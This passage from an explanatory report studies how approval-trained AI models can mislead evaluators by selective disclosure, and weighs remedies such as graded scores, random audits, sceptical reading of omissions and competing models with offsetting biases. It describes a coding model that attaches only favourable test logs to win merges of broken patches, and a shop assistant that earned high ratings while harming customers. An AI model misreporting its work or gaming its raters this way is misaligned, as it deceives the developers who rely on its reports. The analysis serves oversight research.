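If an evaluator who updates correctly gives a score equal to her posterior, selection earns nothing, as shown earlier. But real scales have a limited number of grades, and the reward jumps a little from each grade to the next. Suppose there are L grades, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the evaluator divides her posteriors into L equal bands, one for each grade. As long as the prior p lies below the top band, the most persuasive policy beats full disclosure by

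p ÷ (L − 1)

At a prior of 0.30, a yes-or-no verdict gives the model a gain of 0.30 per patch. With five grades the gain falls to 0.075, and with eleven it falls to 0.03. The larger gain returns if developers turn the grades back into a verdict, for example by training only on answers that got at least four stars.

This remedy takes few resources, but it doesn't help if the evaluator is a naive reader. The grade also has to measure the right thing. The shop assistant trained on immediate feedback received mostly fives for satisfaction while harming its customers. Those ratings were used only to measure the result, not in training, so they are not a test of graded rewards.

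#### Access to the evidence

An evaluator who sees everything the model saw doesn't have to rely on what the model chose to report. In the corrected rerun of Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose during training when the model and its reward model could both read the whole passage. This is encouraging, though other changes may explain part of the rise. But reading everything takes time that the model's report was supposed to save the evaluator.

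Random audits are a compromise. Suppose the evaluator reads only the report most of the time but checks all the evidence for a randomly chosen share s of approved patches. A broken patch that she approves earns 1 point if she doesn't audit it and costs the model P points if she does. Recommending broken patches stops paying when

P > (1 − s) ÷ s

If auditors check one patch in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9 points, and if they check one in four, it has to exceed 3. The audits must cover the evidence itself, since checking only the sentences in the report would again push the model from lying to omission. They must also be random, or the model may learn which patches nobody audits.

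#### Scepticism towards silence

A naive reader could learn to ask what a report leaves out. Even a simple reminder may help, as one did in Enke's experiment. But if some omissions are innocent, a reader who treats every omission as bad news will judge some reports too harshly.

In the earlier test-log example, 60% of patches work, 30% have a conclusive log, and the model attaches only the favourable logs. Each merged patch counts as +1 if it works and −1 if it is broken.

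| What the developer does | Net gain per 100 patches |
|---|---|
| Merges every patch, with or without a log | 20 |
| Rejects every patch shown without a log | 18 |
| Learns which patches have a log, and rejects those whose log is missing from the report | 32 |

Blanket scepticism does slightly worse than trust here, because the developer also rejects 42 working patches that never had a log. She does best when she knows which logs exist. Software that automatically records every check would show her this, whereas a list written by the model might omit some logs.

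An evaluator's scepticism is more useful during training if the model can run additional checks. Rejecting patches that lack logs then rewards the model for producing them, and if every patch had a log, the developer's net gain would reach 60. But a very suspicious evaluator may reward a visible but futile attempt over a sensible decision to stop, a problem Lang and colleagues describe as overjustification.

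### Adding rival models

All the remedies so far keep a single sender. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues ask whether several models, each with its own bias, can together serve a user as well as a single aligned model. Their example is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's objective rewards good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug's maker sponsors a model, the biases cancel out when the objectives are averaged.

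The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' payoffs comes close to the user's own payoff. In mathematical terms, the user's payoff must lie near the *convex hull* of theirs. There must be weights w₁ to wₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state

|w₁ × U₁ + … + wₙ × Uₙ + c − U| ≤ ε

U is the user's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and U₁ to Uₙ are the models' payoffs. The user doesn't have to know the weights. Collina and colleagues prove guarantees for three settings, and each guarantee holds in every equilibrium among the companies that deploy the models.

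1. The user talks to all the models and makes the best use of what she learns. If an aligned model could have taught her the best action, she loses at most 2ε compared with having that model.
2. The user honestly reports her current estimates during the conversations, and then chooses better actions more often but not always. She does nearly as well as if she had all the information, provided that what she knows and what the models know largely overlap. Her loss includes 2ε, an estimation error and a cost for her imperfect choices.
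3. The user evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one. She again loses at most 2ε, whether or not an aligned model could have taught her the best action.

The proof for the third setting is by contradiction. Suppose the user's payoff is below the guarantee. Any company could then switch to the policy an aligned model would use, and she would choose its model. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so the aligned policy would not raise any company's payoff, or the weighted average of those payoffs. That average is within ε of the user's payoff in both cases, so the aligned policy could raise her payoff by at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

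Collina and colleagues tested the condition by giving a language model 100 rewordings of one prompt and treating each as a separate AI. The best weighted average matched the target judgments with 52% less error than the best single AI on ethical scenarios and about 71% less on film ratings. They also computed equilibria of the third setting for three small tables of payoffs, each with five or six AI models. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often did much better with two models than with one. These simulations show that the mathematics works in small cases, but none of them involved a language model trying to persuade anyone.

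The equilibrium assumption is demanding because it requires companies to adjust to one another's models and users to understand how each model selects what it reports. Collina and colleagues give an example without that adjustment, in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose biases cancel exactly, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. Each lawyer chooses the policy that would work best if the other didn't exist. The judge's payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone unheard, so hearing both lawyers doesn't improve her payoff. Companies that train each model against its own raters, without regard to competitors, may be closer to this case than to the equilibrium.

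#### Markets with many users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the third setting to users who want different things. If companies can use a different policy for each user, then under a version of the averaging condition, every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned model that had only the information the relevant companies all have. A company can win over a poorly served user without changing what it tells anyone else.

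If each model must treat everyone alike, all users can end up uninformed even when the same condition holds. In the paper's example, two users want the same information. One company mildly wants the first user to have it but strongly wants the second not to, and the other company has the same preferences with the users swapped. A shared policy informs both users or neither, so both companies prefer to reveal nothing. The guarantee returns if the companies can reveal everything they know and meet a stricter condition, that each company's payoff is itself close to a weighted sum of users' payoffs.

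Personalization helps because companies compete for each user. Collina and colleagues note that a single sender can use private messages to exploit each receiver separately. In the coding case, a model without competitors and with access to each developer's approval threshold could recommend as many broken patches as that developer would accept.

#### When every model has the same bias

One way to meet the averaging condition is for each model's payoff to equal the user's plus an independent error that averages to zero. Collina and colleagues calculate how many such models are enough. With two actions and two states, 254 models bring the simple average within 0.1 of the user's payoff with 95% probability. If the models share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it from the average.

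This is a serious problem for approval training, because companies that use similar raters may reward the same omissions. Suppose every coding model gets 1 for a merge and 0 for a rejection, whether or not the patch works. The developer's payoff is 1 for merging a working patch, 0.5 for rejecting a patch and 0 for merging a broken one. Every weighted average of the models' payoffs values both kinds of merge equally, so ε is at least 0.5 and the guarantee is empty. If ten models all use the most persuasive policy, the developer does no better than with one model, and no model can gain by switching, since no policy gets more than 60 merges per 100 patches from a developer who updates correctly.

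That result depends on Collina and colleagues' assumption that each model earns from every merge, even when the developer used a competitor. If a model earned only from its own users, it could attract every developer by being slightly more informative than its rivals. Its rivals could do the same until all of them disclosed everything, but only if developers could tell which model was the most informative.

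A rival with the opposite bias would also help. Suppose one model earns a point for each merge, another earns a point for each rejection, and the developer picks the more useful of the two. If the policy she is using leads to more than 30 merges per 100 patches, the second model gains by offering full disclosure, which brings the number down to 30. If it leads to fewer than 30, the first model gains by offering full disclosure. Only full disclosure is therefore stable. These two payoffs don't satisfy the averaging condition, so that condition is sufficient but not necessary. A developer could try to create such a rival by training a second model to find reasons for rejecting patches, as long as its reward doesn't come from the same raters' approval.
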